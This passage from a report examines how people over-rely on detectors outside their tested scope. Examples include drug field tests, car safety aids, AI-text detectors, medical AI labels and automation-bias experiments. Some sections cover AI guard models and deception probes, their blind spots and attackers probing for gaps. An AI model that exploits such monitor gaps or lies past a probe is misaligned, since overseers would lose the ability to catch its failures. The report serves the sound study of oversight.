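That estimate is about 4 percent of the arrests involving a test. The Reason Foundation also says that research has found error rates as high as 38 percent in some contexts. The figures may be compatible, partly because the share of positive results that are wrong depends on what police test. Suppose a test always detects drugs but also reacts to 10 percent of harmless substances. If 90 percent of the samples are drugs, about 1 percent of positive results will be wrong. If only half are drugs, about 9 percent will be wrong. *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* notes that the tests' true error rate remains unknown, so the estimate of 30,000 people is only a rough indication of the scale of the problem.

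A March 2026 Colorado law bars police from arresting someone solely for misdemeanor drug possession on the basis of a roadside test, according to the magazine Reason (2026). Police must instead issue a summons to appear in court, and the court must disclose the test's known error rates before the defendant enters a plea. Both houses of the legislature passed the law unanimously.

The summons is likely to help more than the disclosure, because a defendant waiting at home has much less reason to plead guilty before the laboratory reports its results. The effect of the disclosure will depend on which error rate the court gives. A defendant who hears that 4 percent of positive results are wrong may decide very differently from one who hears 38 percent, and the evidence doesn't settle which number to use. The law is too new for its effect on convictions to be known.

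According to SAN, the only other state law on these tests is in Nebraska, where people in prison can challenge the results. The law gives an innocent person a way to correct a conviction, but only after serving part of the sentence, and it doesn't reduce the pressure to plead guilty.

### Blind-spot and collision warnings

Blind-spot monitoring warns drivers of vehicles that are hard to see in the mirrors. Many of these systems don't reliably detect cyclists or pedestrians, and they may miss a car approaching very fast, but a driver who sees no warning light may still assume that the next lane is clear.

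The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018) summarizes a survey of what owners knew about such limits. Researchers at the University of Iowa invited 10,000 owners of 2016 and 2017 models to take part and analyzed answers from 1,212. Only 21 percent of those with blind-spot monitoring knew that it can't detect vehicles passing at very high speeds. A third of owners with automatic emergency braking didn't realize that dirt, ice or snow could block its cameras or sensors.

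AAA's *Drivers Rely Too Heavily on New Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2018), a press release on the same survey, describes the other owners as either unaware of the blind-spot system's limitations or mistaken about what it could detect. These two groups need different help, because someone who is unsure whether the system can detect a bicycle may still look over their shoulder, while someone who is sure that it can has less reason to. The figure of nearly 80 percent combines both groups, so it overstates how many owners held a false belief.

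Nearly 40 percent of owners didn't know the limits of forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking, or confused the two. Some believed that forward collision warning could apply the brakes, when it only alerts the driver. A driver who believes this may wait for the car to brake. About one in six owners didn't know whether their car had automatic emergency braking.

The survey also found that some drivers sometimes replaced their own check with the detector. Among owners with blind-spot monitoring, 30 percent said they at least sometimes changed lanes without visually checking their blind spot. A quarter of owners with rear cross-traffic alerts, which warn of vehicles approaching from the side when the car is backing up, said they at least sometimes reversed without looking over their shoulder.

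Between 502 and 519 people answered the questions about each technology, so chance alone could move the 30 percent figure by about four points in either direction. A bigger concern is that fewer than 14 percent of the invited owners replied, and those who did tended to be older and wealthier than drivers in general. People may also underreport habits they know are unsafe. The true figure for all drivers could therefore be quite different, though the behavior is unlikely to be rare.

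AAA reports that 84 percent of owners trusted their blind-spot monitoring, the highest figure for any of the systems, although few knew that it has difficulty with fast vehicles. That trust may be reasonable in ordinary traffic. An owner who has seen the light come on correctly hundreds of times has good evidence that it works for cars driving alongside, but very little that it works for motorcycles approaching at twice the speed.

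Training might help, but only about half of the owners who bought from a dealership recalled being offered any on the technology. Nearly 90 percent of those who recalled an offer completed the training, so a lack of interest was probably not the main obstacle. These figures don't show whether the trained owners knew more or checked their blind spots more often.

AAA also estimated that blind-spot warnings could help prevent 318,000 crashes and 274 deaths a year if every vehicle had them. Drivers who stop looking over their shoulders will lose some of that benefit, but the survey didn't link anyone's habits to crashes. The systems could still make driving safer overall, even with a substantial minority of owners misusing them.

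### Detectors of AI-written text

In January 2023 OpenAI released a free detector that labeled text by how likely it was to be AI-written. The announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reported that on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the detector caught 26 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human-written ones.

OpenAI advised against using the detector as a primary decision-making tool. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, performed much worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on computer code. People could also edit AI-written text to avoid detection. The detector was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer on text very different from its training data.

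At these error rates, both a flag and the lack of one were weak evidence of who wrote an essay. If an AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 essays and the detector performed as it did in OpenAI's test, it would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the human-written ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged essays would be human-written. Among the 893 unflagged essays, 74 would be AI-written. The lack of a flag would therefore lower the probability that an AI wrote an essay only from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

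OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. It had published the scope statement with the detector six months earlier, so users had the main numbers from the start. The detector was too inaccurate to be much use even to people who followed its stated limits.

Universities had meanwhile adopted other detectors quickly. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reports that Turnitin, a company that checks student work, had run its detector on 65 million essays in three months. If students had written nearly all of those essays themselves, each percentage point in the false alarm rate would have meant roughly 650,000 wrongly flagged essays. How many students this harmed would depend on what teachers did next. A teacher who failed a student because of a flag, instead of using it as a reason to talk to them, would be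 going against the kind of advice OpenAI gave.

The number of essays checked therefore measures how widely universities used the detector, but not how often anyone misused it. The figures are also from 2023. Language models and detectors have changed a great deal since then, so the figures don't show how accurate current products are.

### AI guard models and deception probes

There is very little public evidence of people trusting AI guard models or deception probes beyond their validated scope. To provide such evidence, an incident report would have to record which detector was running, what its makers had tested it on and which other check someone had skipped because of it, as well as what the AI system did.

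The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare. Stroke software has been in hospitals since 2018 and its makers must report certain problems to the FDA, yet the public evidence of misuse is largely a letter with no numbers. A company that relies too much on a guard model may never find out what the model missed, and may have good commercial reasons to keep quiet if it does.

Of the five cases, OpenAI's text detector works most like a guard model. Like many guard models, it was a language model with extra training to sort text into categories. OpenAI warned that the detector could make confident mistakes on text unlike its training data, and this applies to neural network classifiers in general. A guard model could therefore give a very low risk score to an unfamiliar kind of dangerous response, and a developer could take that score as strong evidence that the response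 was safe.

Stroke software is a better comparison for how people would use such a tool, because it checks a stream of cases and alerts a busy specialist to a few of them. But hospitals are supposed to have a radiologist read every scan, flagged or not. An AI company whose models produce millions of responses a day cannot have people read them all, so for most responses there may be nobody to catch what the detector misses.

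### How often misuse happens, and what causes the harm

To work out how often people misuse a detector, researchers need to know how many times it was used. The ACLU of Georgia has counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests, but there is no matching total of face recognition searches. A dozen wrongful arrests would be an alarming rate in a thousand searches and a very low one in a million, although the harm to each person would be just as serious. The true number of wrongful arrests is also probably higher than the known number, because some people never learn that software led the police to them.

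Public cases also overrepresent false alerts. Someone who is wrongly arrested knows that something went wrong and may find a lawyer, but a patient whose clot went unnoticed may never learn that the software raised no alert or that a doctor relied on it. Most of the documented harm in these five cases therefore comes from people acting on a false alert, though a missing alert may do just as much damage.

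Surveys can give rates, but only for what people believe or say they do. The AAA Foundation's survey is the best evidence here that people let a detector replace their own check. But it can't show how many of the drivers who skip the check would also skip it in a car without the system, since some people have never reliably looked over their shoulders.

The same difficulty arises in individual cases. Detroit's police chief blamed the photo lineup for Woodruff's arrest rather than the software. But if she was in the lineup only because the software had matched her, avoiding either the false match or the lineup mistake would have prevented the arrest. Without the false-positive drug tests, police might still have arrested some people on other grounds, but would have let others drive home. A stroke specialist who missed a clot after receiving no alert might also have missed it without the software.

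Researchers can separate the detector's effect from these other causes by giving similar people the same cases, with and without its help, and comparing their mistakes.

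## What the law requires of scope statements, and what they say

US medical device law uses written limits on a device's use, such as those for stroke software, mainly to control what makers may claim. Doctors are free to go beyond those limits. The European Union has passed rules that will bind many users as well as makers, but not before December 2027. Makers of AI safety detectors largely decide what to disclose. The better scope statements list some of a tool's weak points but seldom give the share of each kind of failure the tool will miss.

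### Whom a scope statement binds in the United States

A doctor who relies on stroke software to check an artery outside its label does not break federal device law. 21 U.S.C. 396, often called the practice-of-medicine exemption, prevents that law from limiting a health care practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, as long as the practitioner has a legitimate relationship with the patient. The patient can still sue if the doctor was negligent.

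The maker has much less freedom. The same statute preserves the ban on promoting unapproved uses, and the FDA looks beyond the label to decide which uses a maker intends. Under 21 CFR 801.4, it considers the maker's "objective intent," which it may infer from advertising, what sales staff tell customers, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. If salespeople told hospitals that no alert meant no stroke, the FDA could treat ruling out strokes as an intended use, whatever the label said. The maker would then be selling the software for a use the FDA had never reviewed.

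The FDA amended its regulation on intended use in 2021 to clarify that it won't infer intent solely from a maker's knowledge that doctors use a device in an unapproved way. Without this protection, makers might avoid finding out how customers use their products. But the rule also lets a maker earn money from an untested use as long as the maker doesn't encourage it.

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through clearance, in which the FDA finds a product substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA normally considers only the uses on the proposed label. Under 21 U.S.C. 360c, however, it can require the label to address another use if people are reasonably likely to use the device that way and could cause harm by doing so. This power depends on reviewers foreseeing that use. The label of the first stroke software didn't specify which arteries it covered, and the FDA didn't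 warn health care providers about untested arteries until more than four years later.

In January 2025, the FDA issued guidance on how makers can tell doctors about research on unapproved uses (*Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses*). The studies should be scientifically sound, and the maker should disclose their limitations, state clearly that the FDA has not approved the use and keep the material separate from advertising. If a maker follows these recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication alone as evidence of a new intended use.

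Under this policy, the maker of a stroke tool could send hospitals a study of how well the tool finds blockages in an artery not listed on its label, which would give doctors some evidence to use instead of guessing. But makers have more reason to send out studies showing that their products work beyond the label than studies showing that they don't.

No comparable US rules cover a guard model that checks a chatbot's answers, because it isn't a medical device. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims about it, but no regulator has to approve its intended use before release.

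### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or detecting cheating in exams, and systems that form part of certain regulated products. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to scope.

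| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that give the system's intended purpose, accuracy and limitations |
| 14 | Provider, partly through the deployer | Make it possible for people to oversee the system, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias |
| 25 | Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | Take on the provider's duties |
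| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works |

Article 13 requires more than a list of intended uses. The preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, calls for information on a system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance." The instructions must also cover known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy. A provider who knew that its exam-cheating detector missed most students using a second device would probably have to disclose this. The duty may be hardest to enforce against providers who test the least, because a provider who had never tested for second devices would not know of the weakness, though a regulator could reply that it was foreseeable.

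Article 14 mentions automation bias, but it requires only that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of it. Being aware of the bias doesn't give a busy reviewer more time to check the system's output.

Article 25 covers people who use a tool for a new purpose. Deployers who repurpose someone else's system for a high-risk use take on provider-level obligations (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). If a company bought a guard model that filters abusive chat messages and used it to screen job applications, it would have to meet the provider's testing and documentation requirements itself, because screening applicants is on the high-risk list.

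Most of the out-of-scope use described so far would not trigger this article, because it applies a tool to a new kind of failure rather than to a new high-risk purpose. For example, a developer might rely on a probe that researchers tested on instructed lies to catch spontaneous lies in a coding assistant. The purpose would still be detecting deception, and checking a coding assistant for lies is not on the high-risk list.

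The clearest difference from US device law is Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the instructions for a high-risk detector told deployers to have someone read every unflagged case, a deployer who stopped doing so would be breaking the law. But vague instructions would place few limits on deployers.

None of these four articles applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amending law postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four articles. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems on the high-risk list and August 2, 2028, for those embedded in regulated products.

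The delay is partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Providers writing their instructions early therefore have little official guidance on how much detail to give about a system's limits.

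Other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain practices. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists further bans that took effect on December 2, 2026. Since August, the Act has also required some providers and deployers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content. This disclosure helps people recognize an AI system but doesn't cover what the system fails to detect.

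Even after 2028, most guard models and deception probes will probably fall outside the high-risk rules, since checking a chatbot's output is not in itself on the list of high-risk uses. One possible exception is a detector that serves as a safety component in running an electricity grid.

### Why a disclaimer may not count

Makers often try to limit a product's scope with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis." In its guidance on digital scribes, which record a medical consultation and write up the notes, Australia's medicines and medical devices regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), explains why this may not work. A scribe that only transcribes or summarizes what people said is not a medical device, but one that suggests a diagnosis or treatment probably is. The supplier must then register it unless it is exempt.

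In one of the guidance's examples, a maker advertises a scribe purely as an administrative aid, with a disclaimer that it offers no clinical suggestions. But users can ask the scribe for "insights," which include possible diagnoses and treatments. The TGA considers this scribe a medical device, and an on-screen notice that the insights don't replace a health professional's decisions would not change that.

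In another example, the scribe only summarizes consultations, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves patients' outcomes. This scribe is also a medical device, but only because of those claims. A feature or a claim can therefore widen the intended purpose, and a general disclaimer can't narrow it again. The TGA also considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design and marketing.

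If a regulator applied the same approach to AI safety tools, it would judge a product sold as a "deception detector" by that name, even if the maker disclosed in the small print that it had tested the product only on instructed lies. The maker would have to change the name, test more kinds of lie or accept responsibility for the wider claim.

Under the guidance, developers should also reduce the risk of foreseeable misuse through design or other protective measures before considering warnings. Stroke software, for example, might label every unflagged scan "awaiting radiologist" instead of showing nothing. The clinician would then see that the check was unfinished without having to remember the manual.

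The TGA's guidance accompanied a review of the scribes on sale. That review followed the TGA's 2025 report on medical software, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes the report as saying that in many cases users did not know a product contained AI. A statement about the AI's limits is unlikely to help these users.

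Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that, in its scribe review, the regulator identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 responses to a voluntary survey and then examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed more information and two were probably not devices. These judgments are preliminary and cover only the most popular products, so the share of products that are medical devices could be quite different across all suppliers.

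Many of the AI scribes had started as transcription and paperwork tools and gained new features later. In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, the TGA official in charge, listed "scope creep" and too little monitoring of foreseeable risks among the problems found. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports Duffy's announcement that the regulator was moving from discussions with suppliers to compliance action. Scope creep makes it harder for users to stay within a tool's limits, because a doctor who checked a scribe carefully before buying it may find a diagnostic feature in it a year later. The TGA advises health professionals to check regularly whether updates have changed a product's purpose, but this is a demanding task for a busy clinic.

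Accounts differ on the suppliers' motives. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, writes that none of the suppliers had registered their software as a medical device and that they had used disclaimers to avoid oversight. Information Age quotes the regulator as saying, more mildly, that some suppliers "may not have previously considered" the requirements. Both could be true of different companies. Either way, patients and doctors were using diagnostic features that no regulator had reviewed. Yesil reports that the share of surveyed general practitioners using scribes rose from 22 percent in 2024 to 40 percent by late 2025.

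US rules allow similar reasoning, since the FDA can infer a maker's intent from a product's design as well as from its label. But this reasoning only determines whether a disclaimer legally protects the maker, not whether it makes users more careful.

### What audits of medical AI documents find

Many makers disclose little in their intended use statements, even where the law requires them. Of the 139 statements that van Leeuwen and colleagues collected, 78 covered three or fewer of the six basic items. The results for tools that detect abnormalities or triage scans are the most relevant to safety detectors.

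| Item named in the statement | Detection tools (36) | Triage tools (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Disease or medical indication | 58% | 94% |
| Part of the body | 67% | 94% |
| Patient population | 19% | 11% |
| Type of user | 56% | 94% |
| Setting in which to use the tool | 19% | 17% |
| How the tool works and fits into the task | 83% | 100% |

Triage tools had more complete scope statements than detection tools on most items, but almost none specified which patients the tool was for. A radiologist could learn, for example, that a tool checks for bleeding in the brain, but not whether the maker intended it for children.

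Even a statement with all six items may leave out what a user most needs to know. One complete statement was for software that estimates the risk of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. It specifies the patients, the specialists who should use the software and how close together the tests must be, but gives no error rate. The audit's six items also didn't include the cases a tool is known to miss. A manual may give such details, so the audit doesn't show that makers kept them from buyers. The makers of 46 other listed products never supplied a statement, and theirs may have been worse.

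Stricter law did not clearly lead to fuller statements. Makers had certified 32 of the products under the EU's current device regulation and 107 under the older, less demanding rules. The statements specified the intended patients for 31 percent of products under the current regulation and 18 percent under the older rules, but this difference could be due to chance. They named the disease or condition for 53 percent of products under the current regulation, compared with 67 percent under the older rules. The two groups contained different kinds of product, so this is only a rough comparison.

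Van Leeuwen and colleagues also found disclaimers in 56 statements, and in 13 of these the disclaimer contradicted what the maker claimed the product could do. One product listed suspected findings on chest X-rays and showed where they were, but its maker wrote that it was not a diagnostic device and should not help determine a patient's care. Such a list seems to be of little use to a doctor under those conditions. A doctor who has to ignore part of a statement to use the product may start ignoring the rest.

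A device's advertising can also differ from what the regulator reviewed. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the marketing of 119 devices with the public summaries of their FDA clearances. They classed 15 devices (12.6 percent) as discrepant because the marketing mentioned AI or used related terms such as "predictive analytics," but the summary did not mention AI. The marketing of another eight suggested AI with words such as "smart."

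The 12.6 percent figure does not show how many makers promoted unapproved uses, because a maker could advertise a device's AI and still sell it only for the use the FDA had cleared. The figure may understate how often AI claims were unsupported, because its denominator includes 52 devices with no AI claim in either document. Among the 59 devices openly marketed as using AI, about a quarter had no matching statement in the summary. Clark and colleagues may also have missed some claims, because marketing material was hard to obtain for some devices.

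At least one of the 15 discrepant devices also seems to have been advertised for a wider purpose than the FDA had cleared. The FDA cleared the NovaGuide 2 ultrasound system to help measure and display blood flow in the brain, as an addition to standard practice. Its advertisement described it as capturing data "to identify brain illnesses and diseases." A hospital that believed the advertisement might take a normal result as evidence that a patient had no such disease.

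A label can match the marketing and still have little evidence behind it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main measure such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The researchers relied on trial links in FDA documents and an automated search of published papers, so they probably missed some independent studies.

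Accuracy tests can show what a detector misses, so a scope statement can be useful even without a trial of patient outcomes. But only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup of patients, such as women or older people. Some makers may therefore leave patient groups out of their statements because they never analyzed their results by group. If so, a rule requiring fuller labels would also have to require more testing.

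### What makers write about AI safety tools

A model card is the closest thing an AI model has to a label. It is a short document that describes how developers trained and tested the model and what they intend it for. Publishing one is mostly voluntary. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most often, and the limitations and evaluation sections among the least often. Many of these models came from hobbyists and small research projects, so large companies' cards are probably fuller.

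Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, a guard model from April 2025, lists 14 categories of harm and some of the model's weaknesses. Judging defamation, intellectual property and election content can require up-to-date facts that the model lacks, so Meta suggests using more complex systems where these harms matter a great deal. The card also warns that Meta tested the model mostly on prompts with only a few images, and that attackers may be able to fool the model.

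This is more candid than most of the radiology statements, and a developer can act on it. But a list of categories describes what the maker wanted the guard to flag, and users may read the names more broadly than the maker did. One of the categories is privacy, so a company might reasonably expect Llama Guard 4 to recognize requests that break the EU's data protection law. In the independent tests described earlier, it caught only 3 percent of them. Meta's category covers the exposure of sensitive personal information, which is much narrower than the law.

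The card for Prompt Guard 2, also from Meta, sets a narrower scope. The model is meant to detect prompts that explicitly try to override an AI system's earlier instructions. An earlier version had a separate label for text that might cause a system to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. The card also says the model can process only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so developers must split longer texts. It warns that attackers may adapt to the model and that some attacks depend on the particular application.

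Telling users that a tool no longer looks for something is especially helpful, because people who used the earlier version might otherwise assume the new one still does. But the card doesn't give the share of attacks outside its definition that the model would still catch, so a developer worried about those attacks would have to test it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, have no fixed list of harms. The developer writes a policy, and the model checks whether a piece of content violates it. OpenAI disclosed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still perform better, and that the safeguard models can be slow and expensive to run on large amounts of content. These disclosures help a developer choose between tools, but they can't cover which violations of a new policy the model will miss, because OpenAI has never seen that policy. Anyone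 who adopts such a model has to find its limits and document them for colleagues.

These three documents name broad weak areas more often than they give rates for particular failures. For the lie-detecting probe described at the start, a statement giving such a rate could be two sentences long: "In testing on the smaller model, this probe flagged 9 percent of spontaneous lies. Do not treat an unflagged answer as honest, and do not drop other checks because of this probe." The researchers had already measured that figure, so including it would have taken almost no extra work. Untested failures are harder to describe, but a maker can at least list the main ones under "not tested."

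Makers have some reasons not to disclose what their tools miss. A list of the attacks a guard model misses could help attackers, although they can also find the gaps by trying prompts until one gets through. Long lists may go unread, and customers may choose a competitor whose card mentions fewer problems, even if the competitor's product is worse. A common format would reduce this last problem because customers could easily notice a blank beside "failures missed".

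It is much harder to find out whether anyone reads these statements. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads tended to rise. This suggests that a card can affect which model people choose, but a developer could download a model because it looked well documented and never read the section on limitations. In radiology, van Leeuwen and colleagues found that makers rarely published the statements, so many users could not have read them.

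## Experiments on automation bias: what people do when the aid is silent or wrong

Few people may read a detector's scope statement, but how much this matters depends on what they do when the detector misses something or gives a wrong answer. Most automation bias experiments test how people respond to wrong advice. The few that test missing alerts are more relevant to narrow detectors, which usually raise no alert outside their scope. In these experiments, people with an aid overlooked problems that people without one often caught.

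### A simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simplified version of a pilot's job. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, in eight sessions of about eight minutes each. Students had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a computerized aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

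Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which an aid missed six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41 percent of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map contradicted them.

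According to Skitka, these students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. But those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map tended to overlook more events.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, but about two fewer on the events it missed and about four fewer on the events where it gave wrong instructions.

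Each missed event therefore reduced performance about three times as much as each correct announcement improved it. At those rates, an aid that never gave wrong instructions would help only if it announced at least three events for each one it missed. The detector in the earlier worked example catches 10.5 failures and misses 29.5, so people reviewing cases with its help could do worse than people reviewing them alone. The comparison is rough because people who noticed that an aid missed most events would probably rely on it less.

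In a second experiment with 144 students, two people watching the same display overlooked as many unannounced events as one person did. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how many events they overlooked. People can check a wrong instruction, but they have no reason to start looking when an alert is missing.

### Cancers the software did not mark

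The closest laboratory match to a narrow detector that raises no alert comes from breast screening. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested software that marks suspicious places on a mammogram. Twenty readers from UK screening centers used it while deciding which of 60 women to recall for further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer. The researchers had deliberately chosen cancers that the software handled badly. It marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11 and put no marks on 9.

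Readers recalled 21 percent of the unmarked cancers. The researchers then gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software to test whether these cancers were simply hard to see.

| Cases | Recalled by readers with software | Recalled by readers without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
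| Healthy, marked (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, unmarked (18) | 6% | 12% |

The unmarked cancers were hard for everyone, but readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many as readers without it. Senior readers later examined all the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six were probably impossible to detect on a mammogram. When those six were excluded, readers recalled 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54 percent without it.

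The lack of marks on these cancers may not explain the whole difference, because readers who had the software recalled fewer women of every kind. Their odds of recalling a healthy woman were roughly half the other group's. Halving the odds of recall for the unmarked cancers would by itself lower the rate from 46 to about 30 percent, so a general reluctance to recall could account for about 16 of the 25 points. Using the software may have caused that reluctance, since nearly half of the cases had no marks. But the two groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first group's results and couldn't assign readers at random.

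The readers had reason to rely on the software. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy women. An unmarked case therefore had an 8 to 25 percent chance of being cancer. In the new set the chance was 33 percent, and nobody had told the readers that the software would now miss two-thirds of the cancers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful. A developer who moves a detector from familiar failures to unfamiliar ones could also be unaware that it now misses more of them.

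Some readers may also have used the software to help judge what they saw, though its makers designed it only to draw attention to places worth examining. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that some readers noticed an abnormality and then dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

*Automation bias in action*, a recent study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, avoids the problem of unequal groups by testing the same people twice. Ten readers from the UK's national screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammography cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool missed cancer in 14 of the cases. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

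When the tool wrongly flagged healthy cases, however, the readers' median specificity on those cases rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports. The readers may have learned to distrust the tool's alerts while still trusting it when it flagged nothing. They may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, like the readers who used software in the older study. Everyone worked without AI first, so the order could explain part of the change.

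In all three experiments, the aid missed something it was supposed to catch. None tested a failure outside the aid's stated scope, so there is still no direct measurement of how people respond to that kind of silence, which matters most for narrow detectors. Someone who knows about the limit might look harder, but someone who doesn't would have the same reason to relax as the mammogram readers. A direct test could give doctors brain scans with blockages in arteries that stroke software doesn't cover, and compare how many they find with and without the software.

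### Following wrong advice

Professional pilots also follow wrong alerts. Aviation Today reports that nearly all the pilots in a set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire message, though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other signs of fire were available. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that shutting down the engine without other signs would be less safe.

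Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice, in an experiment described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that includes how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented the ratings. To build trust, the researchers gave correct ratings for the first ten mammograms. Of the next 40 ratings, 12 were wrong.

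| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the first column shows how readers did with correct suggestions, which may have helped them, rather than how they would have done alone. The experiment is still good evidence that experience reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

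People can also make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A language model listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw these in only some of the consultations.

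When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8 percent of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8 percent where the doctor couldn't. Most of the agreement would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points might be automation bias, but they could also be chance, as the odds ratio was 2.08 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.89 to 5.19, which includes 1.

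The AI still helped on average. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with the AI's help and 62.3 percent without it. But the researchers had chosen difficult cases and barred doctors from looking anything up, so the benefit may be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

In another 2026 trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors could consult a language model on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which evidently didn't fully protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

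Doctors can also rely on a model too little. In a 2024 trial in the same review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult cases, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with access may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't establish why they gained so little from the model.

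### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The difficulty of checking an aid's answer seems to strongly affect how much people defer to it. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort and when they viewed AI favorably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, similarly concludes that people defer to an aid more when its output is harder to verify. This is discouraging for deception probes, because checking whether a model has lied can take much longer than checking a gauge.

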